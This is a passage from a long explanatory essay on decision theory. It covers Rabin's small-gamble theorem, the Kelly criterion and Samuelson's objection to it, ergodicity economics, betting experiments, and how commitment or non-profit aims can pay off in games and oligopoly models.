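Because u is concave, the left side is at least 110 × u′(w + 110), and the right side is at most 100 × u′(w − 100). Hence

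u′(w + 110) ≤ (10/11) × u′(w − 100)

These two levels of wealth are $210 apart, so marginal utility falls to at most 10/11 of its previous value with every additional $210. Someone who became $21,000 richer would value an extra dollar less than one ten-thousandth as much as before.

We can scale utility so that marginal utility is 1 at the agent's current wealth. The next $210 then adds at most 210 units of utility, the $210 after that adds at most 210 × 10/11, and so on. The total never exceeds 210 × 11 = 2,310 units, however much the agent wins. Losing $210 lowers utility by at least 210 units, losing another $210 lowers it by at least 210 × 11/10, and eight such losses, or $1,680 in total, lower it by more than 2,400. An agent who always refuses the small bet must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning any sum at all.

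### What the theorem counts against

Rabin and the economist Richard Thaler argued in 2001 that this result made expected utility theory an implausible account of how people treat risk. They favoured an explanation based on loss aversion, in which people compare outcomes with their current position and give more weight to losses than to gains.

Cox and Sadiraj reply that the axioms don't specify what the outcomes are, so an agent could have a utility function over changes in its wealth instead of its total wealth. In their example, the utility of a change y is y^0.9 for gains of at least a dollar and 0.9y + 0.1 for anything lower. This agent won't risk $100 on an even bet unless it stands to win about $149, so it refuses the small bet however rich it is. But it will risk $1,680 for an even chance of winning $3,412, which is not absurd. *Comments on the Risk and Time Preferences in Economics*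 similarly traces Rabin's result to two assumptions, that people maximise expected utility and that they rank levels of final wealth the same way whatever they start with.

Without the second assumption, an agent can choose differently between the same levels of final wealth, depending on what it is used to having. Suppose Cox and Sadiraj's agent has $1,000 and refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $140. Somebody then takes $100 from it, waits until it has got used to having $900, and offers it either $100 for certain or an even chance of $240 or nothing. The agent now takes the gamble, because its utility is about 69, compared with 63 for the sure $100. Both choices were between ending up with $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $900 or $1,140. The agent satisfies the axioms if outcomes are changes in wealth, but no single ranking of final wealth fits both choices. Some theorists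 therefore regard this approach as part of prospect theory, a rival account in which people judge outcomes from a reference point, rather than as expected utility theory.

Other critics doubt Rabin's premise that people would refuse the bet over such a wide range of wealth. Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006), in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*, calculated how much risk aversion such refusals imply and compared it with empirical estimates. They concluded that rejecting small gambles is consistent with expected utility. Harrison and colleagues tested the premise directly by offering 590 students the same small risks on top of different sure amounts. For example, a student might choose between $15 for certain and an even chance of $7 or $25, and later between $135 for certain and an even chance of $127 or $145. The estimated probability of choosing the safe option fell from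 68% when the sure amount was $15 to 33% when it was $135. (The risky option was always worth between $0.50 and $1.50 more on average, so the cautious students gave up a little expected money.)

The premise failed for these students. But the result is also a problem for the view that utility depends on total wealth. Another $120 would make a student with a few thousand dollars in the bank only slightly richer, so if she were thinking about her total wealth, it should hardly change her attitude to an $8 loss. She may just have compared the $8 with the other amounts on the screen.

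In *A note on concave utility functions*, Monti, Grant and Osherson (2005) tested people at a single level of wealth, which avoids the argument over what they would do if they were much richer. They asked 51 students for the smallest gain that would make them accept an even chance of losing a given amount, and for the largest loss they would risk for an even chance of winning that amount. One student would risk $10 to win $11, but only $6 to win $10. If his utility is concave, the first answer implies that he would accept a bet of $10 against $10 whenever his chance of winning is above 52%, and the second implies that he would refuse it whenever the chance is below 62.5%, so the two answers conflict for any chance in between. Of the 51 students, 46 gave conflicting answers of this kind at least once. This counts against concave utility over changes in wealth as well as over total wealth,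 since the two cannot be told apart when wealth is fixed. However, the bets were hypothetical, and some of the conflicts may reflect careless answers about exact break-even points.

A more recent result suggests that theories other than expected utility have the same difficulty. People already face risks from their jobs, houses and pensions. In *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2023), Mu, Pomatto and colleagues show that, with plausible amounts of such background risk, no theory, including prospect theory, can combine three assumptions: people are averse to small gambles, they take their other risks into account, and they never choose an option that lowers their chance of reaching some levels of wealth without raising their chance of reaching any other. I think people who turn down a small favourable bet are mostly considering it in isolation.

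Whichever explanation is right, someone who refuses an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 gives up $5 in expected money. (The effect of many such bets on her wealth also depends on whether they compound.)

### When utility is linear in money

An agent that maximises expected wealth in every choice must have a utility function that is a straight line in wealth. If its wealth can be anything from 0 to M dollars, it must be indifferent between w dollars for certain and a lottery that pays M dollars with probability w/M and otherwise nothing, because both have an expected value of w dollars. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(M) = M, the lottery's expected utility is (w/M) × M = w, so u(w) must also be w. An agent whose utility curve bends will give up expected money in some choices, and the axioms allow the curve to bend in either direction.

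If the prizes have no limit, the axioms can even rule out a straight-line utility function. An agent with U(w) = w would assign infinite expected utility to Peter's game. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of playing would have infinite expected utility, so the agent would prefer it to a certain $1,000. The same is true of any chance above zero, but continuity requires some lottery between playing the game and getting nothing to be exactly as good as the $1,000. Logarithmic utility avoids the problem in the original game, but not if the prizes grow fast enough, for example if heads on toss n brings Paul's wealth to e^(2^n) ducats. Kenneth Arrow concluded, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a rational agent's utility must have an upper bound. If he was right, beyond some point even an enormous increase in wealth adds almost nothing to the agent's utility.

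## Repeated bets: why the largest expected wealth can mean ruin

An agent with U(w) = w always picks the gamble with the highest expected wealth. If it can stake its winnings on further gambles, this policy may leave it almost certain to go broke.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a gambler with $100 can bet any part of her money on heads at even odds. Every dollar she stakes brings back $1.20 on average, so her expected wealth after the first toss is highest if she stakes everything. The same goes for every later toss. If she stakes everything ten times in a row, her expected wealth is

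100 × 1.2^10 = $619

But she has to win all ten tosses to have anything left. The chance of that is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, and she would then have $102,400. The other 99.4% of the time, she ends up with nothing.

Now suppose she stakes 20% of her money each time. A win multiplies her wealth by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8, so her expected wealth grows by only 4% a toss and reaches $148 after ten. The median number of wins is six, which leaves her with

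100 × 1.2^6 × 0.8^4 = $122

She has a 37% chance of finishing with less than $100, but she can't lose everything. Staking everything gives her the highest expected wealth and the lowest possible typical wealth. After a hundred tosses, the two measures are much further apart:

| Share staked each time | Expected wealth | Typical wealth | Chance of finishing below $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $724 | $450 | 6% |
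| 20% | $5,050 | $749 | 18% |
| 30% | $33,930 | $437 | 30% |
| 40% | $220,000 | $78 | 54% |
| 100% | $8.3 billion | $0 | almost 100% |

A gambler who stakes 40% of her wealth on each bet multiplies her expected wealth by 2,200, but she will probably lose money. Her expected wealth is high because of a few very long winning runs.

### Kelly's criterion

The 20% stake comes from a formula by John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire while he can still bet on them at even odds. If the messages are always right, he should bet all his money on every game and double it each time. If each message is instead right with probability q and wrong with probability p = 1 − q, betting everything still maximises his expected capital. But Kelly thought this would be little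 comfort, since after many bets the gambler would probably be broke.

Suppose that he stakes a fixed fraction f of his capital on each bet, and wins W and loses L of his first N bets. His capital has then gone from V₀ to

V = V₀ × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L

Taking logarithms and dividing by N gives his average growth per bet:

(1/N) ln(V/V₀) = (W/N) ln(1 + f) + (L/N) ln(1 − f)

By the law of large numbers, W/N approaches q and L/N approaches p as he keeps betting. His long-run growth rate is therefore

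G(f) = q ln(1 + f) + p ln(1 − f)

This curve is concave, so it peaks where its slope is zero:

q/(1 + f) − p/(1 − f) = 0

which gives f = q − p, or 2q − 1. For the 60% coin, the best fraction is 20%. Growth is then about 2% a toss, and the gambler's money typically doubles every 34 tosses or so.

Maximising G means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth on each bet, just as an agent with Bernoulli's utility function would. But Kelly wrote that he used the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, which lets us apply the law of large numbers, and not because of how much the gambler valued his money. If the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, Kelly thought he should maximise his expected winnings each week. With the 60% coin, a hundred such bets bring in $20 on average, and the median gain is also $20, because expected and typical wealth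 differ only when the gains compound.

The formula also needs the right probability. A gambler who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 70% of the time will calculate a stake of 40%, which typically turns $100 into $78 after a hundred tosses. She could be entirely consistent and still end up with much less than a better-informed gambler. Investors who know that their estimates may be wrong often stake much less than the formula recommends. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (Ziemba, 2016) gives the example of Mohnish Pabrai, who considered an investment with an estimated 80% chance of at least doubling, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. He invested 10% of his wealth, although the Kelly stake was 97.5%.

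### How long is the long run?

Kelly showed that his gambler would eventually get ahead of anyone who always staked a different fraction, and stay ahead. He left open what would happen against rivals who change their stakes. The statistician Leo Breiman answered this in 1961 for a much wider class of favourable games. He compared a gambler who maximises expected log wealth with a rival using any other strategy. If the expected logarithm of the rival's wealth falls further and further behind hers, the ratio of her wealth to the rival's grows without limit, with probability 1. Breiman also showed that, when the gamblers are trying to reach a very large target sum, no rival can expect to reach it in appreciably fewer bets than she does.

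These results hold in the limit, and the best strategy for a finite game can be more complicated. Breiman conjectured that the quickest way to reach a fixed target, on average, is to make Kelly bets up to some threshold and then try to win the rest in a single bet. *How Not to Win a Million Dollars* (Hayes, 2011) gave a counterexample fifty years later.

The better strategy can also take a long time to pull ahead. Suppose one gambler stakes 20% on each toss of the 60% coin and another stakes 10% on the same tosses. The first gambler has about a 70% chance of being richer after a hundred tosses and about a 94% chance after a thousand. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* concludes that the long run "can be quite long" for risky investments, such as many business ventures, although a moderate number of plays may be enough when the risk is low.

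A large number of good bets does not guarantee a profit either. Ziemba describes a simulation in which an investor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each of which returns an average of $1.14 for every dollar staked. Some are bets at even odds with a 57% chance of winning, while others pay five to one with a 19% chance. In 1,000 runs, Kelly betting produced a median of $17,269, and 166 runs ended above $100,000. But 130 runs made no profit, and the worst ended with $18. Staking half the Kelly amount lowered the median to $8,043 and left only one run above $100,000, but it cut the number of runs without a profit to 46.

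Breiman described the strategy as conservative, and it is, compared with staking everything, but Ziemba, who has recommended and used it for decades, considers it very risky in the short term. The mathematician Edward Thorp used the Kelly criterion at casino blackjack (Thorp, 2006). Card counters make many similar bets in a row and can estimate their odds fairly well, so the theory suits them better than someone deciding whether to buy a house.

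### Samuelson's objection

In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, the economist Paul Samuelson (1971) agreed that a Kelly investor is "virtually certain" to end up richer than someone who follows a different strategy, if the sequence is long enough. But he pointed out that this does not make the strategy best for an investor whose utility is not logarithmic, however long the sequence. He made the argument again in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), a paper written almost entirely in words of one syllable.

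In letters to Ziemba, Samuelson imagined three investors. Tom's utility function is √w, Dick's is ln w and Harriet's is −1/w. All three are risk averse, Tom the least and Harriet the most. If they each have $100 and can bet on the 60% coin a hundred times, Tom's best plan is to stake 38% of his wealth every time, Dick's is to stake 20% and Harriet's 10%. For each investor, the table shows the typical wealth their plan produces, then the certainty equivalents of their own plan and of Dick's.

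| Investor | Typical wealth with own plan | Value of own plan | Value of Dick's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | $111 | $5,050 | $1,979 |
| Dick | $749 | $749 | $749 |
| Harriet | $455 | $276 | $100 |

Tom and Harriet would both have higher typical wealth if they copied Dick, but both would be worse off by their own rankings. Dick's plan is worth exactly $100 to Harriet because a stake of 20% leaves the expected value of 1/w unchanged on every toss:

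0.6 × (1/1.2) + 0.4 × (1/0.8) = 1

She is therefore indifferent between never playing and following Dick's plan, whether for a hundred tosses or a million. For her, the small chance of ending up nearly penniless cancels out the large typical gain.

Tom has the opposite reason for rejecting Dick's plan. He knows that Dick has an 82% chance of being richer than him after a hundred tosses, and a 99.9% chance after a thousand. But when Tom comes out ahead, he is often far ahead. If 70 of the first hundred tosses land heads, Tom has about $369,000 and Dick about $43,000. Dick's plan is worth even less to Tom, relative to his own, when they play for longer. It is worth about two-fifths as much after a hundred tosses, and less than a sixth as much after two hundred.

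In the same paper, Samuelson considered investors whose utility has both an upper and a lower limit. They do best by varying the fraction they stake, usually taking more risk than a Kelly investor when they are poor and less when they are rich.

The two sides disagree less than their debate might suggest. Kelly had already conceded that if the betting stops after a fixed number of rounds, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with being rich. Ziemba calls Samuelson's points "theoretically correct". He also quotes the economist Harry Markowitz, who thought it natural to say that the faster-growing portfolio "does better" in the long run, but denied that every investor with a finite life should therefore choose it. Markowitz added that the Kelly rule does become best for very long games if investors care about their growth rate rather than their final wealth.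 Harriet doesn't have that preference, and no axiom of expected utility theory requires her to.

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson also considered repeated bets whose gains add up instead of compounding, and attacked the belief that an insurer necessarily reduces its risk by insuring more ships. A loss is less likely over a hundred one-dollar bets on the 60% coin than on a single bet, but the largest possible loss rises from $1 to $100, and the standard deviation of the total from about $1 to about $10. Some writers concluded that expected utility theory wrongly rules out accepting a long series of good bets if one would refuse a single bet. Ross (1999) showed that accepting such a series is consistent with the theory, and quite usual.

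### Peters and ergodicity economics

In 2019, the physicist Ole Peters argued in *Nature Physics* that much of economics had gone wrong by averaging over possible outcomes when it should average over time. His best-known example is a fair coin that increases a player's wealth by 50% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails. The player stakes everything she has on every toss. Her expected wealth grows by 5% a toss, because

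½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

But one win and one loss, in either order, multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Her typical wealth therefore shrinks by about 5% a toss, since √0.9 is about 0.949. If she starts with $100 and plays a hundred times, her expected wealth is about $13,150 and her median wealth is 52 cents. She needs at least 56 heads to make a profit, which has about a 14% chance of happening.

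A quantity is ergodic if its average over time, for a single player, equals its average over all possible outcomes. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) uses Peters's coin as a simple example of a non-ergodic process. Because the player's gains and losses compound, changes in her wealth are not ergodic, but changes in the logarithm of her wealth are, and their average is her long-run growth rate. If the coin added or subtracted a fixed number of dollars, changes in wealth itself would be ergodic.

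Peters and his colleagues conclude that people should choose a utility function that fits the way their wealth changes, using a logarithm when gains compound and a straight line when gains add up. This approach is known as ergodicity economics, and it often gives the same advice as older theories. Peters's earlier paper, *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), acknowledges that its solution is mathematically equivalent to Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, but it rejects Bernoulli's reasons.

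Expected utility theory has never required anyone to maximise expected money, so the coin is not a counterexample to it. Dick would refuse to stake everything on the coin. If he could choose his stake, he would bet a quarter of his wealth each time, and his typical wealth would grow by about 0.6% a toss. Tom would also refuse to stake everything, though narrowly, because each toss would lower the expected value of √w by about 0.03%. An agent with U(w) = w would stake everything.

 

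In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), Peters and Alexander Adamou make the stronger claim that agents who don't match their utility functions to the way their wealth changes will obtain "less wealth and utility than agents who do". The part about wealth is true of long-run growth, as Kelly and Breiman had shown, but false of expected wealth. The part about utility is false if it means the agent's own utility, because Harriet and Tom would each get less of it by switching to the logarithm.

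In *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023), the economist Alexis Akira Toda complains that Peters never defines the economic problem he is trying to solve. Toda reads him as recommending that people maximise the growth rate of their investments, and quotes Peters describing his "modest contribution" as framing known results about growth as a question of ergodicity. On that reading, Samuelson's objection applies unchanged to Peters.

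*Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) extends the approach to games between several players. It starts from the premise that a list of money payoffs does not determine a player's utility function. Samuelson would have accepted this. The disagreement is over whether the way wealth grows can determine what that function should be.

### How people bet on a biased coin

In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) tested how people handle compounding bets when they know the odds. They gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. Most were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms. The instructions stated in bold that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. Participants could stake any part of their balance on either side and kept whatever they had at the end, up to a limit of $250 that they learned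 about only when they came close to it.

In simulations, anyone who kept staking a fixed share of between 10% and 20% on heads had about a 95% chance of reaching the limit. Only 21% of the participants reached it, even counting everyone who finished with at least $200. Another 28% went bust, which Haghani and Dewey defined as finishing with less than $2. The average payout was $91, whereas good play would have brought in nearly $240.

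The average stake was 15%, which looks sensible, but individual participants varied their stakes erratically. Eighteen bet everything on a single toss at some point. Some increased their stakes after losing, and others made small, constant bets. Only five had heard of the Kelly criterion, and two of them did little better than break even or double their money.

The Kelly criterion doesn't fit this game exactly, because winnings were limited and most participants presumably had savings besides the $25, which gave them less reason to be cautious. But even someone who cared only about her expected payout should have bet moderately, because moderate stakes made her almost certain to get the full $250. Without the limit, expected wealth would have been far higher than typical wealth. Haghani and Dewey calculated that 300 Kelly bets would turn $25 into $3.2 million on average, with a median of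 $10,504.

Differences in taste can't explain the bets on tails. Anyone who wants more money should prefer a bet on heads to an equal bet on tails, whatever her attitude to risk. Yet 41 participants bet on tails at least once, and 29 did so more than five times. A few may have doubted the stated odds, but 75% of those who answered a question about it afterwards believed them. The participants who made the most bets on tails tended to make them after a run of heads, as if tails were due.

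### Do people adjust to compounding?

Haghani and Dewey used only one kind of game, so their experiment can't show whether people take different risks when gains compound. Meder, Rabe and colleagues tested this in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021). Their 18 participants learned how various images changed their wealth, then made more than 600 choices between gambles built from those images. In one session the images added or subtracted fixed amounts, and in the other they multiplied wealth by fixed factors. The payout depended on a subset of the choices. Participants behaved roughly as if they had linear utility in the additive session and logarithmic utility in the multiplicative one, as Peters's theory predicts.

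Critics, including Doctor, Wakker and Wang in a 2020 reply to Peters, objected that the two sessions differed in other ways. Participants could not see their current wealth, may have expected to end the two sessions with different amounts, and faced limits on wealth that may have affected the sessions differently. In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (2022), Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues ran further experiments and found that people were more cautious under compounding only when they had to choose quickly.

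Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, with a larger sample and a preregistered plan. Peters was a co-author. They analysed data from 58 adults in Copenhagen, none of whom had training in finance, mathematics or similar subjects. Participants started each session with 1,000 points, which stayed visible on the screen, and made 160 choices between pairs of fair gambles. Each received 500 Danish kroner (about $75) for taking part, plus a bonus of up to 5,000 kroner that depended on their points and averaged 500.

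Skjold and colleagues summarised each person's attitude to risk with a number that is 0 for linear utility and 1 for logarithmic utility. The group estimate was 0.10 when gains added up and 1.06 when they compounded. All 58 participants were more cautious in the compounding session. People who were more cautious than others in one session also tended to be more cautious than others in the other session.

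This is good evidence that people respond to compounding, at least in a laboratory. It is weaker evidence against expected utility theory, because Skjold and colleagues tested a narrow version of it, which requires the same utility curve over a person's current points to fit both sessions. Someone with a fixed utility function over her final points could behave differently in the two sessions. Suppose she has logarithmic utility, has 1,000 points now and expects later choices to bring her total to 10,000. If gains add up, losing 400 points now lowers her expected final total by only 4%, so she can be nearly neutral about risk. If gains compound, losing 40% of her points now also lowers her expected final total by 40%, so she should be much more careful.

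Skjold and colleagues checked whether participants whose wealth differed more between the sessions also changed their behaviour more, and found evidence that they did not. But because that check compares participants with one another, it could miss looking ahead if nearly everyone did it in the same way, as they may have. A better test would vary how many choices remain while keeping the current gamble and points the same. A participant who looks ahead should become more cautious towards the end of the additive session, while one who maximises the growth rate should not.

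## Games in which committed players earn more than money maximisers

In the bets considered so far, the odds did not depend on what the gambler wanted. But other people may act on what they expect her to do, so someone known to care only about money may get worse offers than someone with other aims.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two strangers sit in separate rooms, each with a button marked "keep" and a button marked "give". "Keep" pays $20 to the person who presses it, and "give" pays $30 to the other person. They each press one button, once, at the same time, and never meet.

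A player gets $20 more by pressing "keep" than by pressing "give", whatever the other player does. Two players who each maximise their own money therefore get $20 each, while two who press "give" get $30 each. If only one player gives, that player gets nothing and the other gets $50.

This game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of a conflict between private and joint interests. Holt and Capra, in *Classroom Games*, teach the dilemma with a card game that has the same structure, and report that how much players cooperate depends on the payoffs and on whether they meet again. In a single game, neither money maximiser makes a mistake, because either would have lost $20 by pressing "give". The two givers do better because each receives $30 from the other.

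A giver can be perfectly consistent. Suppose she maximises her own dollars plus λ times the other player's dollars. Giving costs her $20 and brings the other player $30, so she gives whenever λ is greater than 2/3. But her generosity doesn't make her richer by itself, since she gets nothing if she meets a money maximiser. If a giver meets another giver with probability g, and a keeper meets a giver with probability k, their average earnings are

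giver: 30g  keeper: 20 + 30k

Givers earn more only if g − k is greater than 2/3. When people meet at random, g equals k and keepers earn $20 more on average. In a village where people know who is generous and can choose their partners, g − k might be large enough. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that theories of how preferences spread are incomplete if they leave out partner choice, because people's preferences affect whom they are paired with, which in turn affects which preferences do well.

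### The traveller's dilemma

The economist Kaushik Basu devised a game in which money maximisers seem to do far worse. In the story told in *The Traveler's Dilemma* (Basu 1994), an airline has damaged identical antiques belonging to two travellers and doesn't know what they were worth. It asks each traveller to claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, it pays each traveller that amount. If they differ, it pays both travellers the lower claim, adding $2 for the one who made it and deducting $2 from the other.

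If both travellers claim $100, each gets $100. But either could get $101 by claiming $99. If both claim $99, either could get $100 by claiming $98, and so on down. The only Nash equilibrium, a pair of claims where neither traveller could gain by changing hers alone, is for both to claim $2.

Few people play this way. Basu reports in Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma* that most choose $100 or a number close to it. Moro, Auday and Tohmé note that experts in game theory also usually reject the equilibrium claim, even when they play one another, although a small change to the game reverses this. Science News' *Traveler's Dilemma* concluded that in this game "irrationality makes people richer".

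That conclusion is too quick, because a money maximiser should claim $2 only if she expects the other traveller to claim very little. Suppose instead that she has no idea what the other will do, and treats every claim from $2 to $100 as equally likely. Raising her own claim from c to c + 1 gains her a dollar if the other traveller claims at least c + 2. It loses her a dollar if the other claims c + 1, and two dollars if the other claims c. Since 99 − c of the possible claims are at least c + 2, the increase is worthwhile as long as

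(99 − c) − 1 − 2 > 0

so she should claim $96 or $97. Her expected payment is then about $49, compared with about $4 if she claims $2. She is consistent and wants nothing but money.

Basu, in Scientific American, blames the assumption that rationality is common knowledge, meaning that both travellers are rational, both know this, both know that they know it, and so on. Without that assumption, the argument that leads down to $2 can stop at almost any amount.

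We can test this explanation by changing the size of the penalty. If the reward and penalty are R dollars instead of two, the equilibrium is still $2, but the best claim for the uncertain traveller is about 100 − 2R. She should claim about $50 when R is $25, and only $2 when R is $50. In *Anomalous Behavior in a Traveler's Dilemma?*, Capra, Goeree and colleagues (1999) ran the game for real money, with claims from 80 to 200 cents and penalties of different sizes. According to Vecon Lab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* (2025), claims were far from the equilibrium when R was low and converged to it when R was high.

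Becchetti, Basu and Stanca, in *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, changed the two players' rewards and penalties separately. Changing a player's own R had as much effect on her claims as changing both players' R together. The uncertain traveller would behave in the same way, because her best claim depends on her own R and on what she expects the other to claim. High claims are therefore poor evidence that the players care about something besides money. The prisoner's dilemma is a clearer case, because no belief about what the other player will do makes giving profitable, so long as one player's choice has no bearing on the other's. (Newcomb's problem, in which somebody has already predicted the choice, puts that condition in doubt.)

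Science News also describes an explanation by David Wolpert of NASA and his colleagues, who think that people adopt different personae for different circumstances. We can think of a persona as a utility function adopted for the occasion. A persona can be profitable if other people recognise it. Suppose one traveller has a persona that makes her always claim $100, and the other traveller knows this and wants only money. The second claims $99 and gets $101. The first gets $97, which is less than her opponent gets but much more than the $2 that each would get in equilibrium.

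### Threats and promises

In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a person can gain by binding herself to act against her own interest later, if other people know in advance that she is bound. In 1988, the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions such as anger and guilt can bind people in this way.

Anger can protect someone from being cheated. Suppose a landlord is holding a tenant's $500 deposit. The tenant could recover it by suing, but that would cost her $800 in fees and lost earnings. The landlord would also have to pay a fine. If he knows she cares only about money, he can safely keep the deposit. If he knows she would be angry enough to sue anyway, he returns it to avoid the fine, and she doesn't have to spend the $800.

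Her anger is useful only when landlords can recognise it. Suppose all landlords keep the deposit unless they expect a lawsuit, and a fraction q of them can tell that she would sue. She loses nothing to those landlords, but $800 to each of the others. A tenant who never sues always loses $500. The angry tenant therefore does better on average if

800 × (1 − q) < 500

which means that more than three-eighths of landlords must be able to tell.

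Guilt can help someone to borrow. Suppose an entrepreneur can turn $100 into $300, and promises to pay a lender $150 in return for the $100. If she cares only about money, she will keep all $300, so a lender who knows this will turn her down and she will earn nothing. Now suppose she would feel guilty about breaking a promise, so that her utility is the money she ends up with, minus 200 if she breaks one. Keeping all the money gives her a utility of 100, and repaying gives her 150. A lender who knows this will make the loan, and the entrepreneur will earn $150.

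She could also have signed a contract with a $200 fine for default. If the contract were enforceable, a money maximiser would repay the loan and earn the same $150. The money maximiser fails to get the loan because she cannot commit herself to repaying it, and her ability to commit depends on courts and contracts as well as on what she wants.

### Two firms choosing output

Commitment is also valuable when firms compete. Suppose that two firms sell the same product. Each chooses how much to produce, and both then sell at a price that falls as total output rises. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂ units, the price minus the cost of making a unit is 90 − q₁ − q₂ dollars. The first firm's profit is

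q₁ × (90 − q₁ − q₂)

For any given q₂, this is highest when q₁ is (90 − q₂)/2. If both firms choose output this way, each produces 30 units and earns $30 per unit, for a profit of $900.

Now suppose that the first firm has a plant that can only produce 45 units, and that its rival can see this. The rival's most profitable response is to produce 22.5. Both firms then earn $22.50 a unit, so the committed firm makes $1,012.50 and its rival makes $506.25.

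The first firm would have to commit itself to producing 45 units, not just announce that it will. Once its rival had settled on 22.5, the firm could raise its profit to about $1,139 by cutting its output to 33.75. If the rival knew that the firm was free to do this and wanted as much profit as possible, it would not believe the announcement. If both firms committed themselves to 45 units, neither would make any profit, because the price would only cover their costs.

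### Managers who care about sales

A firm's owner can achieve the same commitment by changing what the manager wants. John Vickers studied this in 1985, followed two years later by Steven Sklivas and by Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*. The owners in their model care only about profit, but they can pay their managers for sales revenue as well. If a manager's pay depends on

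α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue

then a manager with α below 1 counts only part of the cost of each unit, and so produces more than a manager who maximises profit. Suppose each unit costs $36 to make. If α is 1/2, the manager acts as though it cost only $18.

The table shows how the first firm's profit depends on whether each manager is paid for profit alone or half for profit and half for sales.

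| First firm's manager | Rival's manager paid for profit | Rival's manager paid for both |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for profit | $900 | $576 |
| Paid for both | $1,008 | $648 |

Whatever the rival does, the first owner earns more by paying the manager for sales as well as profit, because the rival manager expects the extra output and cuts back. The other owner has the same incentive, so both do it, and each firm produces 36 units and earns $648. In this example, an equal mixture of the two is each owner's best contract when the rival uses it, so neither can gain by choosing a different α. The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma. *Managerial delegation theory revisited* describes the model's conclusions as "rather paradoxical", since owners who want profit find it worthwhile to give their managers a reason not to maximise it.

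For this to work, the managers must know about each other's contracts. Fershtman and Judd think this is reasonable because firms seldom change such contracts, and managers can learn about them over time. They also assume that the owners are uncertain about market conditions when writing the contracts. Without this uncertainty, each owner could order the manager to produce 30 units. The other owner could then do nothing to influence that manager, so each firm could earn $900.

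If firms compete by setting prices, the owners want less aggressive managers. Suppose two firms sell similar products, and each sells

330 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price)

units, with both prices measured above the cost of making a unit. Profit maximisers charge $110 and earn $24,200 each. If both owners choose their managers' pay to influence the rival manager, they make their managers act as though each unit cost $15 more than it does. The managers then charge $120 and both firms earn $25,200, so two firms whose managers do not maximise profit earn more than two whose managers do. If only one owner did this, that firm would still gain, earning $24,308. But its profit-maximising rival would gain more, and earn $25,088.

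As the number of firms grows, owners have less incentive to give their managers aims other than profit, because each firm has less influence on the others. Fershtman and Judd prove that managers become profit maximisers in the limit. A monopolist also lacks this strategic reason to reward managers for sales, because it has no rival manager to influence.

In a recent version of the model, *Sales or Profits?* (Brady, 2025), each manager maximises either profit or sales revenue, because Brady argues that a mixed target would be hard to put into practice. When two firms have the same costs and only one maximises sales, that firm always makes more profit than its rival, provided both produce something, because they sell at the same price and the sales maximiser sells more.

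A sales maximiser can earn more than its rival but less than it would have earned by maximising profit. In one of Brady's examples, no customer will pay more than 25 and each unit costs 9 to make. If the price falls by 1 for each unit sold, the sales maximiser earns 26.4 and its rival 5.4, but the sales maximiser would have earned 28.4 if it had maximised profit too. Someone who compared only the two firms' accounts would wrongly conclude that it had the better strategy.

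Maximising sales raises a firm's profit when units are cheap enough to make. If the unit cost is less than a third of the highest price any customer would pay, a firm facing a profit maximiser earns more by maximising sales than by maximising profit. If it is less than a quarter, maximising sales earns more whatever the rival does, and the firms again face a prisoner's dilemma. With a unit cost of 6 in the same example, two sales maximisers earn 19.4 each, while two profit maximisers would earn 40.1 each.

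### Which preferences spread?

One might accept that commitment helps in particular games but still expect money maximisers to win in the long run, because people and firms that make more money grow or attract imitators. *Evolution & Freedom*, a forum post that defends aims other than profit, calls this argument economic Darwinism. Alchian and Friedman both argued that firms that survive competition act as if they maximised profit, whatever their owners intend.

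Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, show that this argument fails in almost all games of a certain kind. They suppose that players can have a bias, such as altruism, spite or overconfidence, which makes them maximise something other than their actual payoff. The bias can be of any size, positive or negative, and everyone can see it. Players with higher actual payoffs become more common. Heifetz and colleagues prove that for almost every combination of game and bias, some amount of the bias raises a player's actual payoff against an unbiased opponent, so the population never settles on players who maximise their actual payoffs.

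The quantity game shows why. Suppose both firms start as profit maximisers, and one then becomes slightly biased towards sales, acting as though each unit cost $3 less than it does. In the new equilibrium, it produces 32 units and its rival produces 29. If its rival had stayed at 30, the extra output would have reduced the biased firm's profit from $900 to $896. But the rival's cut of one unit raises the price by a dollar, which adds $32, so the biased firm earns $928.

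A small bias costs very little because the firm starts at its most profitable output, where the profit curve is flat. The rival's response has no such reason to be negligible. Writing s for the size of the bias, we can split the change in profit into two parts:

change in profit per unit of s = (effect of own output) × (change in own output) + (effect of rival's output) × (change in rival's output)

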